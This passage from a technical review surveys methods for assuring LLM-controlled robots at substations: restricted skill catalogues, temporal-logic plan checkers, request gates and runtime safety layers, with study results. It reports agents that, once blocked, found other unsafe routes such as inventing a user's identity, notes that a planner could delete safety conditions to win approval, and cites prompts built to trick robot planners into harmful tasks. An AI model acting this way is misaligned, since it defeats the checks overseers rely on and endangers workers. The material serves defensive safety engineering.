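The schema checks were active in both LLM versions, so these results measure the value of fixing the order, not of the checks. Ordinary error recovery mattered even more. When the researchers switched off retries, the full system succeeded in only 10 of 40 trials. In a separate task with fruit, the full system succeeded in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, the call was valid, but the arm collided with something because a camera error had put a wrong position in the scene model.

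*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) restricts groups of simulated robots to an approved list of actions and conditions. An LLM turns a command into a behaviour tree, and a parser rejects any tree that contains an action or condition outside the list. Majeed and Majid trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees, then tested it on 50 new pairs. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the parser accepted none of the model's trees before training and 72% after. With two examples, acceptance rose from 94% to 98%.

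The parser also accepts a valid tree for the wrong job, so these percentages don't measure routing coverage. Majeed and Majid call acceptance necessary but not sufficient, and they compared the trees with reference texts instead of measuring whether the swarm did the job. Forcing the output into the schema during generation could raise acceptance to 100% without improving the model's understanding.

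In 1,000 simulated trials, Qin and colleagues' checking layer wrongly rejected none of the 493 authorised requests. For the same mix of requests, that supports a false rejection rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. The researchers caution against reading much into this result. Authorised and unauthorised actions were clearly separated in their simulation, and they expect false rejections in real use, where the distinction is less clear. Every other method they compared also had no false rejections, including one that had no checks and so could not reject anything. Each trial also started from a named skill, so the layer never had to interpret a sentence.

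The layer let through 17 of the 507 unauthorised requests, even though Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass it. Their proof shows that every request goes through the layer's checks, but an unauthorised request can still pass them all if the rules have a gap, for example if they allow a registered skill in an environment where it isn't permitted. Six skills and four environments give only 24 combinations, so listing them all would probably have exposed that kind of gap before the trials began. The trials also used a random draw to simulate the human supervisor's approvals.

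### Proving that one plan solves every case

Enumeration works when the site is fixed and small. A utility with hundreds of substations would prefer a guarantee for all of them, including any it builds later. *Generalised planning* aims to provide one by producing a single program that solves every task of a certain kind, whatever the number and arrangement of the objects.

A standard example involves a worker who walks one way from a shed to a gate, where there are loose nuts to tighten. Spanners lie along the path, and each one works only once. The general plan is to pick up every spanner on the way, then use a fresh one for each nut. Testing it on 100 paths shows that it works on those 100. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, had an LLM write both the plan and a mathematical proof that it always works. The theorem has this form:

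for every starting state s and goal g that satisfy the domain constraints, every step of solve(s, g) can be carried out in turn, and the final state satisfies g.

Here solve is the general plan, a program that takes s and g and returns a list of actions. The model wrote the plan and the proof in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A person still has to supply the constraints. For the spanner tasks, these include having at least as many spanners as nuts and a path with no loops. Without enough spanners, some tasks would have no solution, and the theorem would be false.

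Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Stein and colleagues obtained a checked proof for 12 of 13 standard planning domains. These include ferrying cars, delivering parcels by truck and aircraft, running a lift, stacking blocks and collecting data with planetary rovers. A selection of these domains shows how much the work varied, measured by the number of declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems) that the LLM wrote.

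| Domain | Plan | Proof | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy (packing objects by weight) | 5 | 9 | 9 min |
| Ferry | 7 | 7 | 12 min |
| Logistics | 16 | 46 | 20 min |
| Goldminer | 16 | 71 | 47 min |
| Spanner | 9 | 46 | 49 min |
| Rovers | 17 | 66 | 54 min |

Over the 12 domains, the model wrote 385 declarations for the proofs and 114 for the plans. It had considerable help, since the researchers started from strategies found in earlier work and a program supplied routine lemmas about what each action changes. The model wrote seven of the proofs whole, each in at most four versions. For the other six domains, it returned a message that the proof was too complex to write in one go, so the researchers had it sketch the lemmas and prove them one at a time. This worked for all but Transport, where the plan solved every test task but the model never completed the proof.

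LLMs sometimes get Lean to accept code that doesn't prove the intended result. The pipeline therefore rejects code that redefines notation, requires the theorem to be stated word for word, checks that the proof rests only on Lean's standard axioms, and rebuilds everything from scratch at the end.

For the substation, an engineer could ask for a proof that the robot can isolate any line by opening its breaker, confirming that the current has gone, opening the disconnector, checking it and reporting. The constraints might state that every line has a breaker and that the robot can reach both devices. The proof would then cover every line at every site that meets the constraints. The LLM would finish its work before the robot left the dock, and an ordinary program would do the planning on site. An assessor would need to trust Lean's checker, the translation of the domain into Lean and the constraints,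 but not the LLM's reasoning.

This is the strongest coverage any of these methods offers, but it depends on the goal already being correct. A person or a model still has to translate "Make bay 3 safe for Tom" into "isolate line 3". The theorem also assumes that every action succeeds, although the robot in the Korean switch-off trial sometimes lost its grip.

### Rules that a program checks before each job

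*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) allows for actions that fail. The LLM writes an ordered list of rules, such as "take any move that brings you closer to the goal, unless it risks slipping into the obstacle's path". In the main test, a simulated robot visits three goals on a grid while an obstacle patrols. Each move works with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15.

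Before each job, a program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the worst result the rules could give on the map for that job. The robot may use the rules only if they meet set thresholds, such as a probability of at least 0.8 of reaching each goal and at least 0.7 of avoiding the obstacle on each leg. If the current rules fail, the system tries others from its library, then asks the LLM to write new ones. If those also fail, the system postpones the job.

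The rule lists that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote passed this check on about 90% of new maps, many of them larger than any it had trained on. The best competing method reached 77%. Feedback from the checker was important, since the model's first drafts passed only 43% of the time on one group of maps. On long games of Pac-Man, no rule list passed. Checking stored rules took a median of 2.7 seconds, while writing new ones took about 13 minutes, so operators would want to have their library ready before a storm.

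A substation operator could use such a check to decide whether a route is good enough today, when one bay is closed and the ground is wet. The required probabilities would have to be far higher than 0.8, and the guarantee holds only if the model's slip rates are correct. The researchers also wrote the vocabulary for the rules by hand. When none of the rules applies, their system permits every action and relies on the checker to catch the consequences, but a switching robot should refuse to act instead.

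### What each restriction costs

Every restriction gives up some of the freedom that made an LLM attractive to operators.

| Restriction | A request the robot can no longer handle |
|---|---|
| Ten skills only | "Hold the torch while I look" |
| Objects must be in the site model | "Photograph the puddle under the transformer" |
| Reports follow a fixed form | "Tell Anna there's a burning smell in here" |
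| Steps follow a fixed order | "Skip the photo if the dial looks normal" |

If a supplier could dismiss these requests as illegitimate because the robot has no skill for them, routing coverage would improve every time the builder removed a skill. The robot has the legs and camera it needs to photograph a puddle, so a request to do so is legitimate. An assessor should therefore ask to see which requests the planner refuses as well as its coverage figure.

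A builder can add skills to the catalogue later. Hong and colleagues added the fruit task with one new schema and one new motion template. At a substation, rerunning the enumeration for a new skill would take seconds, but the team would also have to revisit the hazard analysis and test the LLM again, because its input would have changed.

Some restrictions limit a planner's performance less than they seem to. In the kitchen, successes rose from 19 to 29 out of 40 when the LLM no longer chose the order of steps. Replacing the LLM with a script as well gave slightly better results in the simplest scene, but the script was nearly useless in the most cluttered one. The LLM was useful for working out which objects the request meant, but a poor choice for deciding what to do first.

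### Menus and fixed phrases

If the robot can make only 80 calls, a tablet menu can offer all of them. An engineer taps a skill and then an object, so no software has to interpret the request. Routing coverage is complete for everything on the menu, apart from mistaken taps. A *controlled vocabulary* does nearly the same for speech. Staff learn set phrases such as "Robot, open switch three", and a simple parser accepts only those. Speech recognition can still get a number wrong, and a frightened person may forget the phrase.

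The LLM still adds a good deal when it is restricted to a fixed catalogue. It can interpret phrases such as "and the one next to it" and requests in other languages. It can also combine calls, and eighty calls can form 512,000 sequences of three. An operator can say "photograph every transformer in bays 2 to 5" much faster than they can enter it by tapping.

These advantages matter most for inspection, where a mistake usually wastes a few minutes. The builder can therefore leave operate_switch out of the LLM's schema and have staff request it through a menu or a set phrase, with a read-back. The LLM could then not move a switch, however badly it misunderstood an instruction, and the 15 unwanted attempts a year would fall to zero without any testing. Staff would no longer be able to use their own wording for about 180 of their 18,000 instructions a year.

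False reports would still be possible with a fixed catalogue, because check_switch(switch_4) is as valid a call as check_switch(switch_3). The robot can reduce that risk by including a photograph of the switch's number plate in every report, so the engineer can see which switch it checked.

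## Checking plans against formal rules

A catalogue check looks mainly at single calls, but a plan can also be dangerous because of the order of its calls. Opening breaker 1 and then switch 3 isolates a line safely, but reversing the order draws an arc. Engineers can catch such mistakes by writing rules about whole plans in a formal language and having a program check each plan against them before the robot moves. This check can be exact, but errors come from the rules, their translation into the formal language and the program's model of the site.

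### From a safety rule to a verdict

Suppose the site's rule is "Never open switch 3 while line 3 is under load." A person or an LLM first translates it into *temporal logic*, a formal language for rules about the order of events:

G(open₃ → off₃)

G means "at every step of the plan", and the arrow means "implies". The statement open₃ is true at a step where the robot opens switch 3, and off₃ is true if line 3 carries no load just before that step.

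An engineer could also write this rule as a planning constraint. In PDDL, a widely used planning language, each skill has preconditions and effects, and off₃ would be a precondition for opening switch 3. Temporal logic can also require later actions. For example, G(open₃ → F check₃), where F means "at this step or a later one", requires the robot to check the switch after opening it.

The program also needs a model of the site. In this example, the model records that breaker 1 and switch 3 are both in bay 3 and both closed, and that line 3 is under load whenever breaker 1 is closed. An engineer says "Isolate line 3", and the planner puts two steps in the wrong order. The checker goes through the plan and updates the model after each call.

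| Step | Call | Line 3 before the step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go_to(bay_3) | under load | passes |
| 2 | operate_switch(switch_3, open) | under load | breaks the rule |
| 3 | operate_switch(breaker_1, open) | – | not reached |
| 4 | check_switch(switch_3) | – | not reached |
| 5 | send_report(position, control room) | – | not reached |

The checker returns the violation: "Step 2 opens switch 3 while line 3 is under load." This message is added to the planner's next input. The planner swaps steps 2 and 3, and the new plan passes. If the robot could not operate breaker 1, no order of steps would work. After a fixed number of attempts, the planner should refuse and give the engineer the reason.

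A similar rule can prevent some false reports, which the locking bolt does not protect against. The rule G(report₃ → seen₃) allows a report on switch 3 only if the robot has looked at switch 3 during the same job. The checker would reject a plan that inspects switch 4 and files the result under switch 3.

Checking a fixed list of five calls takes almost no computing time. It takes more when plans branch or the robot can choose between routes. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report that existing verified systems can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, which is enough for most substation jobs. Some developers save time by training a small neural network to imitate the checker. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that the assurance then depends on the network's training and error rate, so the check is no longer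 exact.

### Expert-reviewed rules and rules written by a model

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built an early version of this method for household robots. GPT-4 translated safety rules into temporal logic, and experts in the notation reviewed the formulas. A program then blocked any action that would break a rule and gave the planner an explanation so that it could try something else.

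The researchers tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks, with one to five rules each. When the rules concerned the order of visiting rooms, a planner that had them only in its prompt followed them in 56% of runs and completed every task. Adding the checker with unreviewed formulas raised compliance to 84% but lowered task completion to 76%. With expert-reviewed formulas, compliance was 100% and completion was 98%. For a second set of rules, about handling objects, the expert review raised compliance from 94% to 100% and completion from 88% to 98%.

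The review therefore prevented violations and recovered legitimate tasks that mistranslated rules had blocked. These results do not account for sensor errors, because the checker read every object's state directly from the simulator. GPT-4 is now very old, and a current planner would probably follow written rules far better.

Expert review is practical when the rules stay the same for months, but a robot in an unfamiliar building needs rules about whatever it finds there. RoboGuard, the system described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), therefore has an LLM write the formulas during operation. It starts from three general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and the robot's current map. If the map shows a person and a doorway, the LLM might write that the robot must never drive to the person and must leave the doorway after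 entering it.

In 210 simulated runs using prompts designed to trick a GPT-4o planner into planning harmful tasks, RoboGuard cut the share of harmful plans that the robot would carry out from 92.3% to 2.3%. It blocked none of ten safe tasks, but that is a small sample. A checker that wrongly blocked a quarter of all safe tasks would still have about a 6% chance of letting all ten through.

RoboGuard's checker provably enforces whatever formulas it is given, so the remaining failures came from the formulas. When the researchers stopped the LLM from reasoning in writing before it produced the formulas, the rate of harmful plans in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. In one example without this reasoning, the LLM left out the rule about a person and banned the robot from a doorway altogether, which missed a hazard and blocked a legitimate route.

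Expert review is better suited to a substation, where the switching rules rarely change. One reviewed formula can cover all six switches if it takes the switch as a parameter. Only the facts, such as which line is under load, need to change between jobs.

### Checking the request before the plan

A plan can obey every rule on the list even though the robot should never have accepted the request. SafeGate, the checking program from *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, therefore examines the command first. An LLM lists possible hazards and missing information, and the software matches each hazard to a template, written by a person, that states how to prevent it. An ordinary program then chooses one of three outcomes:

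- **reject**, if a severe hazard cannot be prevented;
- **defer**, if critical information is missing or no template fits a hazard;
- **authorise**, in all other cases.

An authorised command comes with a contract that the plan must satisfy. For "Open switch 3", the contract might require the robot to keep its distance from live conductors throughout, open the switch only when the load is off, and abort the job if anyone enters the bay. A solver checks the plan against the contract. If the check fails repeatedly, the command is rejected despite its earlier authorisation.

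The researchers compared five programs on 230 artificial commands for home and service robots. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o. SELP asks an LLM for several translations of a command and keeps the formula that most of them agree on. Converted from percentages to counts, which add up to 229, the results were:

| Program | Safe commands accepted (of 83) | Unsafe commands accepted (of 100) | Ambiguous commands deferred (of 46) |
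|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o with a safety prompt | 43 | 0 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a safety prompt | 10 | 0 | 33 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | cannot defer |

SafeGate has the best balance in this table between blocking unsafe commands and allowing safe ones. It accepted none of 100 unsafe commands, which gives 95% confidence that it would accept fewer than about 3% of similar ones. It held back six (7%) of the safe commands, which would mean three or four delays a day at 50 instructions a day.

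SafeGate's weak point is ambiguous commands. The correct response to these was a clarifying question, but SafeGate gave a definite answer to 33 of the 46. GPT-4o with a prompt returned a question for nearly all of them, but also for almost half of the safe commands.

RoboGuard did much worse here than in its developers' own test. Many of these commands were dangerous because they left something out, such as the contents of a bottle, and a fixed set of rules cannot detect that kind of danger. SafeGate's developers also configured the competing programs, and another team might have set them up better. In another simulation, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks while RoboGuard accepted 28, but that test contained no safe tasks, so a program that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's result.

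### What the planner does after a rejection

A checker that rejects plans without giving reasons can make a robot give up on tasks it could do safely. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, using a system called VIRF on household tasks from SafeAgentBench. VIRF's checker uses formal logic to derive violations and gives the planner the chain of reasons, for example that the pot is metal, the microwave is on, and metal in a running microwave causes sparks.

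| Planner | Plans with a hazardous action | Goal conditions met | Safe tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety rules | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Rules in the prompt, no checker | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
| Checker that only rejects | 0.0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| Checker that explains (VIRF) | 0.0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

Explanations cut the rejection of safe tasks from a third to a fifth, and the planner needed only 1.1 corrections on average. Most of the safety improvement came from giving the planner the rules. The checker removed the last 0.9%, which matters a great deal if the hazard is an electric arc.

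In this test, none of VIRF's plans contained a hazardous action, but it failed to reject 12.1% of the tasks it should have refused. The absence of hazardous actions also depended on the planner. With a weaker model, Qwen-72B, 1.3% of plans contained a hazardous action despite the same kind of check.

Repair can also go wrong if the planner is allowed to change the rules. In the system described in *Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks with Knowledge Graph-RAG and Symbolic Verification* (2025), an LLM writes the preconditions and effects of the larger steps. When the validator finds an error at that level, the LLM may add, change or remove conditions. This is reasonable for finding a workable plan but would be dangerous for safety rules, because the easiest way to get approval for opening a loaded switch is to delete the condition about the load. The planner should therefore have read-only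 access to the switching rules.

Dantas and colleagues describe a more persistent problem with software agents that handle customer transactions. In one study, a checker blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they often found another unsafe route, such as making up a user's identity. Agent-C, another system, did better by enforcing rules while the model was writing each tool call. GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its usefulness rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Nobody has shown that either result holds for robots, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence behind most of the field's main claims as very weak. A builder should still count how many jobs the robot finishes safely as well as how many actions the checker blocks.

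### Instructions with a safe part and an unsafe part

Most checkers give one verdict for a whole instruction, which works badly when only part of the instruction is legitimate. RuleGraph, the system from *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, plans only for the legitimate parts. It makes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule, then merges the plans in stages and checks the result again after each merge.

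The researchers wrote 97 long instructions for a simulated household robot. Most mixed ordinary requests with one harmful request, and a few were entirely harmful. A correct response completed every legitimate part and nothing else. All systems used GPT-4o.

RuleGraph responded correctly to 81 instructions (84%) and never carried out a harmful part of one. SafePlan, an earlier checker, was correct on 19 (20%) and let five harmful parts through. RoboGuard was correct on 16 (16%) and let nine through. SafePlan and RoboGuard had both done well on a simpler set because every instruction in it was harmful, so refusing everything was correct. RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a separate set of entirely safe instructions.

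These results are good, but they are not a formal guarantee. An ordinary program checks whether each step is physically possible, while an LLM judges whether the plan obeys the safety rules. RuleGraph also discards rules that would make a legitimate part impossible. If the LLM mistakenly labelled "open switch 3" as legitimate while the line was under load, RuleGraph could discard the rule that forbids opening it. A substation should exempt its switching rules from any such filter.

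### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

A translation can be valid temporal logic but differ in meaning from the original rule. Suppose the rule in the site's manual is "Never open switch 3 before the load is off." An LLM might produce any of the formulas below, where U means "until" and W is a weaker "until" that does not require the awaited event ever to happen.

| Formula | Read a gauge with the load on | Open breaker 1, then switch 3 | Open breaker 1, close it again, then open switch 3 |
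|---|---|---|---|
| G(open₃ → off₃) | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| ¬open₃ W off₃ | accepts | accepts | accepts (dangerous) |
| ¬open₃ U off₃ | rejects (false refusal) | accepts | accepts (dangerous) |

Only the formula with G is correct. The formula with W is closest to the English wording, but its protection ends once the load has been off, even for a moment. The formula with U has the same gap, and it also makes the checker reject every job during which the load stays on.

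RuleGraph's developers found similar errors in RoboGuard's formulas. When an instruction involved leaving an oven running with its door open, the LLM wrote a rule against switching the oven *off*. Whenever RoboGuard let a harmful plan through, they traced the failure to a wrong formula.

The earlier figure for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, comes from the Planetarium benchmark, where only 24.8% of its formal task descriptions had the right meaning. According to Dantas and colleagues, 96.1% of those descriptions were valid PDDL, and the best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2% of cases. For temporal logic, the leading models produced valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but none of the reviewed studies reported a rate of meaning errors below 10% for open-ended tasks.

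*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for a newer model, GPT-5. The model translated plans and requirements into input for a model checker, which then checked whether each plan met its requirement. On a simplified test, the verdicts had an F1 score of 96.3%, which accounts for both false alarms and misses. This is not directly comparable with the Planetarium results, because a faulty translation can still lead to the right verdict. The models of late 2026 are probably much better at such translation, but none of these studies tested them.

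Engineers can translate a site's safety rules, perhaps 20 for switching, into formulas once and test them on short plans like those in the table, so the site does not have to depend on the model's accuracy for these rules. The plan that recloses the breaker exposes both faulty formulas. Instructions are harder to handle this way because staff give about 50 a day in their own words. If the system translates each one into a formal goal, no expert can review every translation.

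### Gaps in the rules and in the site model

Even a perfect translation covers only the hazards that somebody thought of. VIRF provides clear evidence of this, because Wu and colleagues ran the same checker with different sets of rules. With rules drawn only from safety documents, 11.0% of plans contained a hazardous action, hardly better than the 11.9% for a planner with no rules. Handwritten rules reduced this to 1.0%, and both sets together reduced it to zero. The documents covered chemical and food hazards that the benchmark barely tested, but evidently missed many of the hazards it did test.

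The rule about opening switch 3 also has an obvious gap, since it does not stop the robot from closing the switch while a crew is working on the line. An assessor can look for such gaps by checking which formula covers each hazard in the hazard analysis. LLMs can help draft the missing rules. Wu and colleagues had a model propose rules and cite the sentences that supported them, and an expert accepted, corrected or rejected each one. This process produced 92 approved rules in two days.

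The site model can also be wrong. Its facts may be out of date. For example, a control room can close breaker 1 again after the checker has approved a plan, so something has to check the load again just before the switch moves. Missing facts are more dangerous. Ordinary PDDL treats any fact that is not in the model as false, so if nobody has recorded a worker in bay 3, the checker treats the bay as empty. VIRF's logic treats such a fact as unknown and makes the robot ask. This is safer, but the robot could have to ask a lot of questions at a site with few sensors.

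VIRF's main results also relied on scene descriptions that people had checked by hand. When the researchers tested the system's own image analysis on 30 scenes, it was 76.3% accurate and took nearly three minutes per scene. In a separate test, VIRF stopped to ask whenever its description contained a deliberate contradiction or an unknown property. It might not stop if the camera missed a worker, because that error produces neither a contradiction nor an unknown property.

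A model may also leave out what happens within a skill. For example, the call go_to(bay_3) names only the destination, but the shortest path may lead through bay 2, where a crew is working. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) replaced each such call with the places the robot would pass through. Before the replacement, a checker that looked only at the listed calls accepted all 12 test plans that led through a forbidden place that the calls didn't name. Afterward, it rejected all 12 and still accepted all 14 safe plans.

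In 14 further cases, a real LLM planner wrote the plans and RoboGuard supplied the formulas. GARV found two hidden hazards, but five cases ended without a verdict because of errors in passing data between the programs. A site would have to treat these five as refusals, even though the robot's shortest route was safe in at least two of them.

GARV can also search for a detour. The researchers placed a hazard on the shortest route in 90 tests, and GARV found a safe alternative in 72. In the other 18, no safe route existed within the permitted length. A detour protects the crew only if the navigation software follows it. According to Das and colleagues, their proof holds if the model includes every route the robot might take and the checker recognises every violation of the rule, but it does not cover anything the model omits.

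### Legal plans for the wrong job

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a plan that breaks the rules. Soundness says nothing about routing coverage, because the checker compares the plan with the rules and not with what the engineer asked. Suppose breaker 1 is already open and the engineer asks, "Is switch 3 open?" The rules about load and reports would allow all of these plans:

- open switch 3, check it and report that it is open;
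- check switch 4 and report the position of switch 4;
- go back to the charger.

All three plans satisfy the formal rules but are wrong. The plan to open the switch is the most troubling because the robot changes the state of the grid and then accurately reports the result.

Let V be the set of plans that satisfy the rules in the present state of the site. A sound checker guarantees that any plan the robot carries out is in V. Routing coverage requires the plan to be in R(c), the set of acceptable plans for instruction c, which is usually far smaller. A checker that rejected every plan would still be sound. A *complete* checker, which accepts every plan in V, would avoid needless rejections but would still accept the three wrong plans.

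This kind of check would catch few everyday misrouting errors. The earlier estimates imply about 1,460 wrong choices a year, or four a day, of which about 15 are unrequested attempts to move a switch. If all 15 were attempts to open a switch and the lines were under load 90% of the time, the load rule would stop 13 or 14 of them. Stopping those is valuable, but most of the other 1,445 errors, such as reading the wrong gauge, would break no rule.

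Adding a checker can lower coverage. If a planner routes 92% of legitimate instructions correctly and the checker blocks 7% of those correct plans, about 86% of the instructions result in a correct plan that passes the check. Repairs may recover some of the blocked plans, and the explanation of a violation may occasionally lead the planner to the right skill. An assessor should therefore ask for routing results from tests of the planner and checker together.

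## Safety functions that do not depend on the planner

A plan checker approves a list of calls before the robot moves, using a description of the site that may be out of date. It cannot control the arm once the arm is moving. In the design closest to present certification practice, engineers assume that the planner may request anything at any time, and they give a separate, simpler system the power to stop the robot. That system processes no language, so the methods in IEC 61508 apply to it as usual.

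### The parts of a safety layer

Engineers call this arrangement *runtime assurance*. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system, a simple, verified controller is ready to take over, and a small decision program switches between them. The complex controller can be as unpredictable as an LLM, provided that the switch happens while the simple one can still keep the system safe.

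If the fallback is braking, the decision program must trigger it before the distance d to a person falls below

v × T + b,

where v is the closing speed, T the delay between sensing and braking, and b the braking distance. At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a braking distance of 0.3 metres, the limit is 0.7 metres. A layer that waited until 0.5 metres would brake every time and still hit someone.

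The layer needs its own sensing, so that a wrong entry in the planner's site model cannot cause errors in both systems. Its decision logic should be small enough for engineers to check completely. It also needs final control over the motors or the lock, either because every command passes through it or because it can cut the power. It needs a fallback that works from every state in which the layer might act. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but a walking robot has to stay balanced, and a robot halfway through moving a switch may do better to finish.

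The safety layer counts as separate only if the planner cannot change its program, settings or sensor readings, and no single fault can disable the layer while leaving the robot free to move. A shared power supply may be acceptable if losing it locks every switch. The layer also must not depend on the planner for safety-critical facts, such as which line is dead.

### Safe-ROS in a nuclear store

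In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a safety layer for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The untrusted part of the system is a standard navigation program with no LLM, but the layer would treat an LLM's speed commands the same way.

One requirement from an earlier hazard analysis was that the robot must keep a safe distance from obstacles. The researchers specified that it must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The safety program has a single rule, which sends a stop command and records that the robot has stopped if the laser scanner detects something too close. A second small program, the interceptor, sits between the navigation program and the wheels. It passes speed commands on unchanged until it receives a stop command, and then sends a speed of zero instead.

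| Method | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FRET, a tool for writing requirements | a formula, G(too_close → F stopped) | how soon the robot stops |
| AJPF, a model checker | every run of the safety program satisfies the formula | whether the wheels obey |
| Dafny, a proof tool | the interceptor sends zero speed after a stop request and otherwise changes nothing | whether the real program matches the model |
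| Simulation and laboratory tests | the robot stopped near walls, cones and barrels | rare faults |

The model checker cannot handle explicit times, so "immediately" became "eventually" in the formula, and a program that sent the stop command a minute late would still satisfy it. Even a tenth of a second's delay lets a robot moving at half a metre per second travel another 5 cm. The proof also covers only the program's own records. The program logs "stopped" straight after sending the command, without checking whether the wheels have stopped, so the formula would hold even if the brakes had failed.

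In simulation, the navigation program steered so close to walls that the layer often stopped the robot, and the researchers had to adjust the navigation settings. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles away from their mapped positions, sometimes during a mission, and the robot stopped every time. They don't report how many of these trials they ran, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

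The prototype doesn't yet meet the conditions for separation. The safety program shares a computer and a laser scanner with the navigation program, so if the scanner fails, neither program detects the wall. Benjumea and colleagues intend a deployed version to have separate computers and redundant sensors. British nuclear licensees or regulators would also have to accept the verification tools. The researchers concede that a simple hardware cut-off could do what the safety layer does now. Software becomes worthwhile for more complex fallbacks, such as driving back to the door along a route stored in the safety system.

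*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models a nuclear inspection robot that patrols at full speed, slows down when radiation passes one threshold, and halts when it passes a higher one. The robot ignores the operator's commands while slowed or halted. A model checker covered all 209 states of the safety program and found no deadlock. But halting leaves the robot in the most radioactive spot it has found until a person or another machine fetches it.

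Formulas with the wrong meaning also appear here. Abeywickrama and colleagues wanted the robot to go into slow mode whenever radiation reached the warning level. The formula they list, P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)], requires only that the robot is in slow mode during a warning at some point, so a robot that ignored every other warning would still satisfy it. A separate check in another tool covers the speed command after every reading.

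### Keeping an arm away from the neighbouring switch

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that more closely resembles substation work. A Unitree G1 humanoid operated two safety switches mounted side by side on a laboratory wall. A person in a virtual-reality headset moved its arms, so the untrusted commands came from a person instead of a planner. The hazard was that the tool on the robot's wrist might touch the wrong switch.

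Before each session, the robot stands still while its head camera records about 900 colour and depth images. Someone marks the cabinets and walls in the picture, and a program fits a box around each. The operator then selects the target switch, and the program removes it from the forbidden objects, leaving the other switch and two stretches of wall. A filter compares the next arm command with these three boxes about 50 times a second.

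Let h be the tool's distance from a box minus a 5 cm margin. The filter requires that

h_next ≥ (1 − 0.35) × h.

When the tool is 15 cm from the box, h is 10 cm, and the next command may reduce h by at most 3.5 cm. At 6 cm, the command may reduce h by only 3.5 mm. The tool can therefore approach the margin more and more slowly without crossing it. Control engineers call h a *control barrier function*.

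A command that satisfies the rule for every corner of the tool passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter looks for the closest command that does:

minimise ½‖u − u_op‖², subject to Gu ≤ b.

Here u_op contains the 14 joint speeds the operator requested, u contains the speeds the filter sends, and Gu ≤ b represents 76 limits, 48 on distances and 28 on the joints. If the operator keeps pushing against the margin, the arm returns to its starting pose and waits for recalibration and an explicit restart. Safe-ROS instead lets the robot move again as soon as the stop signals end.

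The operator made 12 attempts from two standing positions, each time trying to operate the target switch and then deliberately steering towards the other one. The robot operated the target in ten attempts and never moved the wrong switch. In both failures, the operator had selected the other switch without moving the robot, which left the target out of the tool's reach. The smallest measured gap to the forbidden boxes was 49.04 mm, because the arm lags slightly behind its commands. This gap is measured in the camera's model, so it does not account for errors in the boxes' positions.

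Twelve attempts without a wrong contact show with 95% confidence only that the rate of wrong contacts is below about 22%. An assessor would also worry about the timing, because the control loop overran its 20-millisecond limit 461 times and the arm once froze for 61 seconds. The tool had slipped past the edge of a box, the geometry program rejected the position, and the arm did not move until the operator ordered a return. A freeze that long could be dangerous if it left a live switch half open.

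Liu and colleagues also simulated a robot finger pressing a button, with nine runs for each method. Without a filter, the robot pressed the button safely in five runs. With a filter that allowed any part of the hand to touch the target, it did so in only six, because another finger could brush against the button's guard. With the full filter, which allowed only the fingertip to touch the target and restricted its direction, it did so in all nine. The physical robot used the filter that allowed contact with any part of the hand. Its switches were not energized, so the study provides no evidence for live work, where an arc could damage the camera that the filter relies on.

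This filter makes a clumsy arm safer, but it would not stop an LLM planner in the operator's place from operating the wrong switch. If the planner mistakenly called operate_switch(switch_4, open), the filter would clear the way to switch 4, the device that needed protection, and guard switch 3 instead.

### Looking ahead, and hardware for performance level d

Some safety layers check several steps of motion at once. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o sent speed commands directly to small wheeled robots. A program used 600 recorded steps of noisy driving data to calculate a region that must contain every position the robot could reach over the next three to five steps. If the region touched an obstacle, the program adjusted the commands. If that failed, the robot followed the last plan that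 had passed the check.

Hafez and colleagues prove that a robot that starts safe stays safe under this procedure, because every approved plan ends in a stop. Their performance tests produced no collisions, and each check took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds. The proof assumes that obstacles stand still and that the robot senses all of them instantly. It therefore covers parked equipment in bay 3 but not a worker who walks in.

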